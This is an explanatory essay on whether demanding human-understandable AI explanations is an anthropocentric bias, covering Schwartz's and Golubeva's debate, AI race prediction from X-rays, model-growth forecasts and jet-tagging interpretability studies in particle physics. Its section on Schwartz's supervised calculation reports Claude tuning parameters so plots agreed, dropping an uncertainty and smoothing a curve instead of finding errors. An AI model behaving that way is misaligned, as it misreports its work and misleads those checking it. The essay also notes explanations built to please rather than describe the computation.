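# Should people demand AI explanations they can understand, or is the demand an anthropocentric bias?

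## What is being demanded, and what "anthropocentric bias" means

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are black boxes, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system's inner workings produce its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether to insist on it. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argues that the wish to understand AI in human terms is short-sighted and reflects an "anthropocentric bias". In *On interpretability in AI*, the AI researcher Anna Golubeva (2022) replies that interpretability should be the field's first concern, because nobody can know when such systems will fail without understanding what drives their outputs.

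A case from radiology shows what the disagreement is about. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally think impossible. Such predictors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that they rank a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and they still performed well on datasets they had not been trained on. When the researchers looked for the cue, they found that body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and that age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they beat chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by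 four. The researchers could not identify any feature of the images that explained the result.

Later work offers a partial and contested explanation. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that more conspicuous bones were associated with a higher predicted probability that the patient was Black, although Gichoya and colleagues had removed the bone-density information and still scored about 0.95. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) lists recording conditions, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, among the major contributors, and *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that the cues are largely non-biological. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 study, which had ruled out imaging-related proxies.

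### Why having every weight is not the same as understanding

A neural network is a program that passes data through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic. In the X-ray case, the network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each racial group. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the hidden layers between input and output often bear no pattern that a person could interpret. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes the results on. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them by making small adjustments over many examples until the outputs are right.

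Anyone who has the network can print every parameter and every intermediate result. The first problem is the length of the printout. Google's language model PaLM, Schwartz's example, has 540 billion parameters, and reading one per second would take about 17,000 years. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model "simulatable" if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in reasonable time, which no one could do with PaLM.

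Having the patience to read every step of the computation would not solve the problem, though. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could find turbulence or temperature by reading through the resulting "mountain of computer tape", because those properties belong to another level of description. Similarly, a record of all the multiplications behind one X-ray prediction has no entry for bone or exposure. Somebody has to work out which groups of numbers, if any, correspond to things people have words for.

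Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. On one classical account in the philosophy of science, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. A full record of a network's weights and arithmetic allows that deduction, however many premises it needs. The network's complexity can therefore keep people from understanding the explanation, but it is still an explanation. On this view, people who call for "explainable AI" lack a *more understandable* explanation. *What is Interpretability?* uses "interpretation" to mean the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The point is sound, but most participants in the dispute use "explanation" more narrowly, to mean a statement given to a person of why a system produced an output, and a printout of 540 billion numbers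 is no use for that purpose.

### Four demands

Lipton argues that people demand an interpretation of a model, even one with a high test score, when the score leaves out something that matters in real use. What it leaves out depends on who is asking, and at least four kinds of people demand interpretations.

A developer wants to know how the model works to find and fix its faults. Golubeva describes a model that classified X-rays well on images from one laboratory and poorly on images from another. An ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system or its input and observe what changes, showed that the model had relied largely on the laboratory's markers at the edge of the image. Such a marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Shortcuts tend to go unnoticed until the model is used on data that differs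 from what it was trained or tested on. This difference is called a distribution shift, and here it came from the change of laboratory.

A user, such as a doctor, wants a reason to rely on the output. Lipton points out that if reliance only means confidence that the model is usually right, then sufficient accuracy justifies it and an interpretation adds nothing. But users also care about *which* cases the model gets wrong. Lipton recounts a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and a test on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had been saving them.

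A person who is refused a loan or parole wants reasons for the decision. Lipton says those reasons must rest on claims that could be shown false, and that there must be a way to dispute the claims and change the decision if they are false. A correct diagram of the network would meet neither condition. Whether people have a legal right to an explanation is a separate question.

A scientist uses a model to understand a phenomenon. But a network learns associations, which need not be causal, so even a complete explanation of the network may not explain the phenomenon. Boge, a philosopher of science, reports a similar view from Emily Sullivan, that AI yields predictions without understanding because people are unsure how the models connect to empirical evidence. He thinks this view does not go far enough, and that AI is opaque in a way that even very complex simulations are not.

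An explanation that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. Suppose a developer learned that the race-predicting network relied mainly on the overall spread of grey levels in the image. That might satisfy the developer, but a patient would still not know whether a *diagnostic* network had used her race against her, because a model that can detect race does not necessarily use it, as *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out. A medical researcher would still want to know why grey levels differ between groups.

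### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing the computation that took place. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* discusses a system whose designers recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played the video game *Frogger*, then trained a model to attach similar remarks to the moves of a game-playing network. People found these remarks more satisfying than more causally accurate alternatives, but the designers conceded that there was no direct causal link between the features the remarks cited and the features that had produced the moves. Lipton warns that tuning explanations to please an audience may produce, deliberately or not, a system that misleads that audience.

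Faithfulness is also stricter than fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as the extent to which a model accurately imitates a black box. A small decision tree might agree with a network on nearly every patient but compute its answers differently, so it would describe the network's computation badly despite its high fidelity.

An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, is simple enough for people to understand directly. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as late payments and the age of accounts. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from analysing a model after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in The Next Web (2020), argues that developers should build intrinsically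 interpretable models because a second model that explains a black box is often unreliable. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several authors have raised the opposing worry that more interpretable systems are likely to be less accurate. Post-hoc work can still aim for a faithful account rather than a merely plausible one, as mechanistic interpretability does by reverse-engineering a trained network's internal computations.

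Lipton's broader complaint is that "interpretability" covers too many of these things. It can mean that a person could simulate the whole model, that each part has an intuitive meaning, that the training procedure comes with guarantees, or only that somebody has produced a helpful commentary afterwards. A model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. The training of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is well understood, but nobody can hold the model in mind if it has thousands of inputs. To match a deep network, it also often needs inputs so heavily engineered that they no longer mean anything to a reader. Lipton therefore denies that linear models or decision trees are interpretable by nature. Nobody can assess the claim that "AI should be interpretable" until the speaker says in which sense and for whom.

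### The charge of bias

Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism are opposite errors. Buckner describes anthropomorphism as attributing human-like psychology to something non-human on too little evidence. Anthropocentrism is treating the human version of a capacity as the standard for having it at all, such as assuming that only animals that navigate by sight could form a mental map, when bats might build one by echolocation. Comparative psychologists have guarded against anthropomorphism for more than a century but have only recently begun to worry about anthropocentrism.

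Buckner adds "anthropofabulation", which means measuring non-humans against an *inflated* picture of human performance. In some studies, experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees through Plexiglas with a stranger, then attributed the difference in performance to species. Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake. Researchers can search for the image that most strongly activates one unit of a network, and in a well-known Google network the results were chimeras, such as a "pig-snail". The same technique also produced chimeras when applied to neurons in a live monkey, so such images are weak evidence of an alien mind. The critics had compared the output of an unusual technique with what people find by introspection, which is a poor guide to what goes on in a human brain.

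These biases concern judgments about ability, whereas the charge against interpretability concerns a request for an explanation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes "mechanistic chauvinism", the dismissal of a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. Someone who asks how the X-ray network works is not dismissing its strategy. They may accept that it outperforms every radiologist and be asking for that very reason.

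Humphreys's "anthropocentric predicament" is a closer forerunner of Schwartz's charge. It is the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys was writing about computer simulation, arguing against the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought it raised few if any new philosophical problems. By his now standard definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person, or any other knower, who does not at that moment know some epistemically relevant part of it, such as a step that helps justify the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know all those parts.

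Under Humphreys's definition, one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so one cannot tell from the label alone how much is missing or whether it matters. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the process and what they know. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds trivial, and a new mathematical technique could make an opaque calculation transparent. Humphreys also distinguished fully automated science from "hybrid" science, in which people still work with the machines. He thought human cognitive abilities could be set aside completely only in the automated case.

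A demand can be relative to humans without being a bias. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Lettering on road signs is also designed for human eyesight, and that isn't prejudice. Millière and Rathkopf rightly describe anthropocentric bias as applying human standards *without adequate justification*.

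The justification for demanding explanations can fail in two ways. People may misjudge what the explanation is for, as when a doctor asks for a simple story to feel at ease, but the story doesn't help reveal errors. Or they may misjudge what they give up to get it, as when a hospital replaces a more accurate model with a more readable one and more patients die as a result. Lipton, who does not oppose interpretability, raises this second possibility when he argues that people should check, before giving up predictive power, that the wish for transparency is more than an institutional prejudice against new methods.

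The charge of anthropocentric bias has to be argued separately for each of the four demands. It is weakest against the person who wants to contest a decision, because she cannot dispute reasons she cannot follow. Whether the developer's demand is justified depends on whether explanations reveal faults that testing misses, which experiments can measure. The user's demand depends on how far a good track record can replace an explanation, and on whether the conditions behind that record still hold. The scientist's demand is the most vulnerable to the charge. If science aims at correct predictions, the wish to understand them might be a human preference that a better predictor could do without. But if science aims at understanding, an accurate prediction that nobody understands leaves part of the work undone.

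## Schwartz's argument that the demand is short-sighted

Schwartz aims his charge at scientists, the people whose demand for explanations is most exposed to it. He is a theoretical particle physicist at Harvard, and his two-page essay came out in *Nature Reviews Physics* at the end of 2022. He observes that researchers hesitate to trust an AI system even when its predictions are testably correct, unless somebody can explain its success in simple terms. He calls this desire instinctive and expects it to become harder and harder to satisfy. The essay does not lay out its steps in order, but they amount to six premises:

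1. Science keeps displacing humans from the centre of things, and human understanding is unlikely to be an exception.
2. AI models grow about tenfold a year and brains do not, so machines will soon pass us.
3. A neural network always outperforms the simple, readable measurements that people extract from it.
4. That gap will widen with time.
5. Machines may use some concepts that people can never understand.
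6. Results that pass tests are worth having even if nobody understands how the machine reached them.

Therefore, Schwartz concludes, insisting on explanations in human terms is short-sighted and reflects an anthropocentric bias.

The claims about growth, networks outperforming readable measurements and the widening gap are empirical, although the last is a forecast. The claim that tested success is worth having without understanding is philosophical, because it depends on what science is for. The other two are partly empirical and partly philosophical. Astronomy showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, but drawing a conclusion from this about the limits of human understanding is a philosophical step. Whether machines use alien concepts, meaning concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human ones, depends partly on what machines do and partly on what counts as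 a translation.

Of the six points, the conclusion needs only some reason to think that full explanations are out of reach and the claim that tested success is enough without them. The argument would survive without the history of astronomy, and growth matters mainly as a reason to expect the gap to widen. The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about tested success. If explanations are unattainable but people need them for something, such as finding a fault before it hurts a patient, then the lack of an explanation is a reason to restrict the system's use, and it is not short-sighted to say so.

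### Copernicus and evolution

Schwartz compares giving up on human understanding to earlier blows to human importance. Astronomy showed that we are not at the centre of the Solar System, geology showed that the planet is much older than six thousand years, and string theory suggests, though this is still a conjecture, that our universe is not the only solution to a theory of everything. He then cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who noted in 1979 that evolution takes about a million years to produce a species, a hundred million to produce a genus and less than ten billion to get from primeval slime to *Homo sapiens*. After 10²⁰ years, Schwartz says, the difference between people and protozoa would be negligible, so it is hard to see how our species could be special.

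These examples support Schwartz's argument less than they seem to. They are good grounds for modesty about our place in nature, and perhaps about our intelligence, but none is a case of science getting further by doing without human understanding. Astronomers came to accept that the Earth moves because they could follow the reasons for thinking so, and people understand the geological evidence for the Earth's age too. Dyson's timescale is also an odd guide to what a laboratory or hospital should ask for in this decade, when the people who rely on the results will all be human.

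Golubeva objects to the evolutionary comparison. Schwartz asks why we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us, and Golubeva answers that we build them. She regards AI systems as tools that people engineer to suit their needs. If people need explanations, getting them is an engineering problem, subject to physical and technical limits. Because AI is not an independently evolving organism, she does not think arguments about the distance between species apply to it. Even if future AI is far more capable than people, it will still be the result of human work, so she sees no reason for defeatism.

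Her reply is partly right. Engineers choose a network's structure, data and training goal, but no one designs the computations that come out of training, so building a machine doesn't guarantee being able to understand it. Her reply does undermine the idea that illegible machines are unavoidable, because developers can decide to build more readable systems and accept any loss in performance. She also says that AI models are not goal-seeking agents and are tools in the same sense as a pocket calculator. That claim is much harder to defend now that companies sell models that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer.

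### Are models growing tenfold a year?

The growth premise is the easiest to test. Schwartz compares a model's parameters with a brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He gives about 1 billion synapses for a honeybee, 10 trillion for a cat and 100 trillion for a person. PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and the leading models of a few years earlier had about 100 million. That 5,400-fold increase would take 3.7 years at tenfold a year, so the tenfold estimate fits the period he was looking at. Our ancestors' brains, by contrast, took 10 million years to triple in size. He expected language models to reach the level of *Homo sapiens* within a few years and surpass us by the end of the decade. He concludes in the caption to the essay's only figure that any hope of interpreting AI "will exponentially fade".

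Tenfold growth each year from PaLM's 540 billion parameters would have produced a model with 5.4 quadrillion by 2026, or 54 for every synapse in a human brain. One of the largest recent models with a published count is Large 4, announced by the French company Mistral in October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026) gives its size, from the technical documentation, as 1.05 trillion parameters. The forecast is about 5,100 times that. From PaLM to Large 4, the parameter count not quite doubled in four years, a growth rate of roughly 18% a year.

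| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active at each step | Total if PaLM had grown tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 540 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 5.4 quadrillion |

Although total parameters rose modestly, the number used on each piece of text fell. PaLM used all its parameters every time. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", which, as Exame explains, uses only certain groups of parameters for each piece of text. It uses about one-eleventh as many at a time as PaLM did. Mistral's models have grown faster recently, but by far less than tenfold a year. The figures for Large 3 in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) imply that the company's largest model grew 1.6-fold in ten months, while Schwartz's rate would have meant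 nearly sevenfold growth.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so an outsider cannot rule out that one of these models is much larger than Mistral's Large 4. But even a model ten times the size of Large 4 would fall short of Schwartz's forecast by a factor of 500. The hardware requirements also make a model on his trend line hard to believe. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that the model takes up about 610 gigabytes even after compression, and that Mistral specifies four data-centre chips to run it. At the same ratios, a model with the 5.4 quadrillion parameters on Schwartz's trend line would take up about 3 petabytes and need some 20,000 of these chips to run a single copy, whereas Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800.

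Schwartz has nevertheless kept the premise. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, describes a talk he gave at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver in March 2026. Schwartz again used the number of parameters as a proxy for intelligence and said that the machines were "still growing by roughly 10 times each year", while people were not growing much smarter. He predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, and suggested that people may be no more able to understand a theory of everything than cats are to understand chess. He was optimistic about the results, and said that with AI, physics could have 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) reports that he had already used this figure in the title of a public talk in Aspen.

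The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, strongly disagreed. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that being a good physicist is essentially about asking questions, which so far only humans do. But Chua notes that Ginsberg and Schwartz each predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions in the next decade. Their exchange was about who will do physics, which doesn't determine whether people will understand the results.

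### Capability has risen by other routes

Schwartz's parameter forecast failed, but Schwartz may still have been right about capability if, as Golubeva argued in 2022, capability does not depend on parameters alone. She doubted that weights and synapses are comparable units, and called the resemblance between artificial and biological neurons "rather spiritual than exact". She recalled an argument that a single synapse is more like a whole multi-layer network, though she did not know whether specialists agree. Large 4 supports her scepticism about comparing models with brains by counting connections. On Schwartz's scale it has a tenth as many connections as a cat, yet Mistral reports that it scored 61.7% on a programming test.

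Golubeva also argued that a model's success depends on the quantity and quality of its data and how that data is presented in training, as well as on the model's size. She said that Schwartz raises the scarcity of scientific text without resolving it. This is a little unfair, since he concedes that size isn't everything, notes that training is becoming more efficient, and suggests that machines could generate their own training data, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did.

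Later progress fits both of them. After releasing a preview of Large 4, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Lautier reports that its score on a test of operating a computer by typed commands rose from 28% to 41%, while its total size stayed at about a trillion parameters. Letting a model run for longer also helps. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, after running for 12 hours, proved a formula about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together. The physicist Andrew Strominger and his collaborators had tried to prove it and failed.

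Language models have improved greatly since 2022, when Schwartz was impressed by Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text. Minerva could answer many college-level questions and show its working, but Golubeva pointed out that it scored only about 50% on high-school mathematics and that language models were far from writing a coherent scientific paper. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a recent test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. He collected 50 problems whose solutions nobody had published, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju and his colleagues gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in those solutions, and the corrected score was 49 out of 50.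 OpenAI has not said how large Astra is, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size.

So the claim that machines are overtaking people at physics is much better supported than the arithmetic Schwartz rests it on. But his argument also depends on how machines gained that capability. A network with ten thousand times as many weights would presumably be much harder to read, whereas a model that improves by writing out more reasoning, or by writing and running a program, leaves text and code that people can at least inspect (though the text may not faithfully describe the computation). In Raju's test, for example, Astra was ahead of the people who had set the problems, and they could still see that it was right. This shows that a machine can outperform experts without becoming unintelligible to them, but the problems were within human reach, so the test provides little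 evidence about what happens far beyond it.

### Will the gap widen?

The residual gap is how much better a model performs than the best human-readable restatement of it. Schwartz's evidence for it comes from particle physics, where networks recognise top quarks by the particles they decay into better than methods based on physicists' knowledge do. People can extract some readable measurements from such a network, but he says the network always does better than those measurements alone, and that this marginal advantage is the key to its power.

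The gap between a machine's understanding and our restatement of it depends on both, but Schwartz forecasts only that the machine will improve. He writes as if people's means of describing what a network does would stay the same. His reason is that we cannot process the machine's language directly, so we can only reduce its understanding to our own language. But human scientific language has grown a great deal. In the same essay, he mentions Einstein's shorthand for sums, Dirac's notation for quantum states and Feynman's diagrams, and says that good notation is of incalculable value in physics.

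Schwartz thinks symmetries matter because they make physics simpler *for us*, since electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. People break a problem into manageable blocks, master those and then generalise. A machine might not need to work this way, and it might be able to appreciate concepts more powerful than symmetry that we cannot. For the same reason, he is not persuaded by the proposal from the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues that a machine which understands something should be able to pass it on to a person.

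Schwartz may be right, but he writes only that such concepts "may never be understandable to human beings", and that possibility is a weak reason to stop trying to understand them. The history of notation suggests that concepts once out of reach can become teachable when somebody finds the right way to write them down. That history doesn't guarantee that people will keep pace with machines, and I know of no argument in the essay that settles whether they will.

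### Is tested success enough?

Golubeva disputes the premise about tested success on practical grounds. She argues that people who don't understand what determines a model's outputs can either use it only where they can check those outputs against known answers, which is too little for science, or use it without knowing its limits, which science should not accept. In her X-ray example, even after the influence of the laboratory markers was removed, the model's performance still varied strongly with the size and resolution of the image, the imaging device, and the patient's age and ethnicity. She argues that better training data may not solve this, because clean and complete data are not always achievable, and she asks how anyone could be sure of having removed every misleading cue.

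Schwartz and Golubeva have different uses of AI in mind. In Schwartz's example, physicists train the network on simulated collisions, so they know the right answer in every case and can produce as many test cases as they like. Golubeva complains that he ignores automated decision-making in fields such as healthcare, which she considers the main use of AI. A hospital has fewer cases, is less certain of the right answers, and treats patients who differ from those in the records. Real collisions can also differ from simulated ones.

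Golubeva can accept that tested success is valuable. Schwartz's conclusion requires the stronger claim that tested success makes an explanation unnecessary, and Golubeva's example counts against that claim wherever the conditions of use can come to differ from the test conditions.

### How Schwartz checks a machine's physics

The 2022 essay ends with Schwartz looking forward to AI-written research that advances beyond his own "cognitive horizon". *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he supervised some AI-written research himself in December 2025, directing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. The account is far from an advertisement, although Anthropic published it on its own website.

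The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He picked this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and check each step. He only typed instructions to Claude and edited no files. Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks and within days had a professional-looking 20-page draft, with plots that matched expectations.

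When Schwartz read the paper, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In one plot, it had left out a source of uncertainty because the resulting variations seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve. Worse, the formula on which the whole paper depended was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first too. He needed hours to work out what was wrong, but Claude could then fix it after a short instruction. He also had models from OpenAI and Google check the calculations, and found a few places where all three models had missed terms.

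The corrected plot looks much like the faked one, so nobody could have told them apart by appearance. Schwartz found the faults because he could follow the derivation, and he made Claude's steps easier to follow with a standing instruction to show each calculation or admit to not knowing. None of this contradicts his essay outright, since he did not ask what Claude's weights were doing, but he did insist on reasons in human terms before trusting the result. The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), credits Claude with performing all the calculations and Schwartz with validating them, and he takes full responsibility for its content. Strominger's group likewise spent a week breaking down the machine's solution for the gluon formula and checking it by hand, according to the Harvard Gazette.

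His next project relies much less on reading the machine's work. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), written with funding from Anthropic, presents a set of programs for exact calculation that a language model operates and extends. The programs compute every number, and Schwartz says that no result depends on the model's judgment. One use is to find exact formulas for Feynman integrals, which physicists need to predict the outcomes of particle collisions. He accepts a formula only if it matches a separate numerical calculation to at least thirty digits, at points not used to derive it. The odds of such a match by chance are about one in 10³⁰. Formulas for thirty integrals have met this standard. Fifteen of them matched published results, and he could find no earlier computation of the other fifteen.

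This is the best case for the premise about tested success, because the test works whether or not anyone knows how the model arrived at the formula. The case depends on an unusual feature of these integrals, since, as Schwartz himself points out, their formulas are hard to produce but easy to check. He also requires an explicit formula, because a numerical value, however precise, does not show which functions make up the answer. The answer therefore has to be in terms that physicists use, even if no one knows how the model reached it.

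In another post, from October 2026, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, Schwartz points out that most science does not come with a thirty-digit test. He describes taking the toolkit into 18 fields in three months. The results were often technically correct but unremarkable, and he needed specialists to steer the work. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. In those fields he was in much the position he anticipated in his 2022 essay, reading research he could not judge for himself, although other people still could.

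## Whether a network's skill can be restated in human terms: the test in particle physics

Physicists have measured the residual gap for several networks like the one in Schwartz's example, so his claim that the network always performs better can be tested. In one study, a single extra measurement nearly closed the gap, while in another the remaining gap was ten times as large.

### Jets, observables and scores

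When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the collision can knock out quarks and gluons, the particles that protons consist of. A quark or gluon cannot travel alone for long, so it turns into a narrow spray of longer-lived particles, which physicists call a jet. Heavy unstable particles produce jets too. A W boson often decays into two quarks, and a top quark often decays into three. If the original particle was moving fast enough, the resulting jets overlap and look like one wide jet. Tagging a jet means working out what produced it. Ordinary quark and gluon jets vastly outnumber the others, so the search for new particles that decay into top quarks depends on good tagging.

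Physicists traditionally tag jets with observables, which are numbers computed from a jet by a fixed formula, such as its mass, the number of particles in it, or how closely its energy follows two directions. People can understand observables because somebody chose each one for a physical reason. A network can instead take the raw jet data as input, as an image or a list of particles, and find its own features.

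The usual score is the AUC, as in the X-ray study. An AUC of 0.95 means that when the tagger compares one W jet with one ordinary jet, it ranks the W jet as the more likely W in about 95% of pairs. The residual gap is the difference between the network's AUC and that of its readable restatement.

### One extra observable

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, studied W jets. Their black box was a convolutional network, which scans an image for patterns in small patches. Its input was a 32-by-32 grid showing how much momentum landed in each cell. They compared it with a small network that combined six standard observables into a single score. The observables were the jet's mass, four ratios built from the energies of its particles and the angles between them, and a measure of how well the jet fits two prongs.

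On simulated jets, the convolutional network scored 0.9531 and the six observables scored 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027, or 27 pairs in 10,000, is small but nine times the statistical uncertainty.

Two taggers can have the same AUC and make different mistakes, so Faucett and colleagues also measured how often two taggers order a pair alike. Call the two taggers' scores f and g, and the two jets x and x′. For one pair, the "decision ordering" is

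DO = Θ[(f(x) − f(x′)) · (g(x) − g(x′))]

where Θ is 1 if the product is positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose the convolutional network gives jet A a score of 0.9 and jet B 0.3, while the six observables give A 0.6 and B 0.7. The differences are 0.6 and −0.1, their product is −0.06, and DO is 0, because the taggers disagree about which jet looks more like a W. If the observables had given A 0.8, the product would be +0.06 and DO would be 1. Only the order matters, so it makes no difference if the two taggers use different scales.

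The average decision ordering, or ADO, is the average of DO over all pairs of one W jet and one ordinary jet:

ADO = ∫∫ s(x) b(x′) DO dx dx′

where s and b give the distributions of W jets and ordinary jets. An ADO of 1 means that the taggers order every pair alike, and ½ means that their orderings are unrelated. The AUC compares a tagger with the truth, whereas the ADO compares two taggers with each other, whether or not they are right.

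The ADO between the network and the six observables was 0.971, so they disagreed on about 290 pairs in 10,000. Exactly one tagger is right about each disputed pair, so a net advantage of 27 means the network was right about roughly 160 of them and the observables roughly 130.

The researchers then looked for one more observable that would settle the disputed pairs as the network did. They searched 7,545 energy flow polynomials, a systematic family of observables. Each polynomial takes groups of cells in the jet, multiplies the cells' shares of the momentum by some of the angles between them, and adds up the results. The members of the family differ in how many cells they group, which angles they use, and the powers to which they raise the shares and angles. For each polynomial, the researchers computed how often it agreed with the network on the disputed pairs alone. The winner was

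Σ zᵢ² zⱼ² zₖ² zₗ² √(θᵢⱼ θⱼₖ θᵢₖ θᵢₗ)

where z is a cell's share of the momentum, θ is the angle between two cells, and the sum runs over all groups of four cells. Squaring the shares gives more weight to energetic particles. The expression is zero unless the jet has energy in at least three directions, so it measures departures from the two clean prongs of a W.

On its own, this observable is a mediocre tagger, with an AUC of 0.803. When the researchers added it to the other six and retrained the small network, the AUC rose to 0.9528, which is within the uncertainty of the convolutional network's 0.9531. Many other candidates did nearly as well, including the number of particles in the jet, which raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the polynomial describes W jets better and the particle count describes ordinary jets better.

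Although the two taggers scored equally well, they still disagreed on nearly 3% of pairs after the seventh observable was added (the ADO stayed at 0.971), and each was right on about half of those. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since two training runs of the same network also order some pairs differently, but the researchers take it as a sign that the seven observables miss some of the network's information. The seven numbers are also still combined by a small network, so a physicist can tell what goes into the score but not exactly how it is calculated.

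The result also depended on which observables the physicists chose to search. Theorists prefer observables that do not change when a particle splits into two travelling in the same direction, or gives off another with almost no energy, because they can calculate such observables from first principles. The best polynomial of that kind raised the score only to 0.9507. The best polynomial overall does not meet this condition, and neither does the particle count. People had to supply the family of candidates, and Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate that step.

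The network did help with the choice, however. In another test, the researchers started from only the jet's mass and momentum, which scored 0.9119. Adding seven polynomials with the network as a guide raised the score to 0.9528. With the correct labels as the guide instead, the score never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary ones, so no tagger can order those pairs correctly. A search guided by the labels also targets those pairs, while the network helped direct the search to mistakes that could be corrected.

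A network given 488 readable observables scored 0.9535, slightly more than the convolutional network. Schwartz's "always" is therefore too strong, because for these W jets, quantities that physicists can define contain enough information to match the convolutional network, although nobody could keep all 488 in mind.

### A formula for quark and gluon jets

In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) attempted a stricter restatement, a one-line formula with no network in it. The task was to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets. Gluons carry more of the charge on which the strong nuclear force acts, so they radiate more and usually produce more particles. But the difference is only statistical, and even in theory there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of jet.

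Their black box was ParticleNet-Lite, a small version of the ParticleNet tagger. It treats a jet as a cloud of particles and updates its description of each particle from that particle's nearest neighbours. It then summarises the jet in 64 numbers and uses them to classify it. Its AUC was 0.902.

The 64 numbers were largely redundant. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of numbers varies most, and recovered essentially the whole score from five directions. The first direction alone gave a score of 0.879, and it tracks how many particles the jet contains and how varied they are. The second tracks how the energy spreads out from the jet's centre, and the third how that energy is divided among the particles. The researchers found no single observable that matched the fourth, and the fifth corresponded loosely to the share of energy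 in charged particles. Most of this network's skill therefore comes from quantities physicists had already named.

They then chose seven observables, trained a small network on them, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that imitates its output. Symbolic regression is a search in which a program generates many formulas, varies the ones that fit best, and penalises length. The formula it found uses five of the seven observables:

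score = 0.89 · tanh³[0.008·C² / (D²·(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008·S·r + 0.56/n] + 0.061

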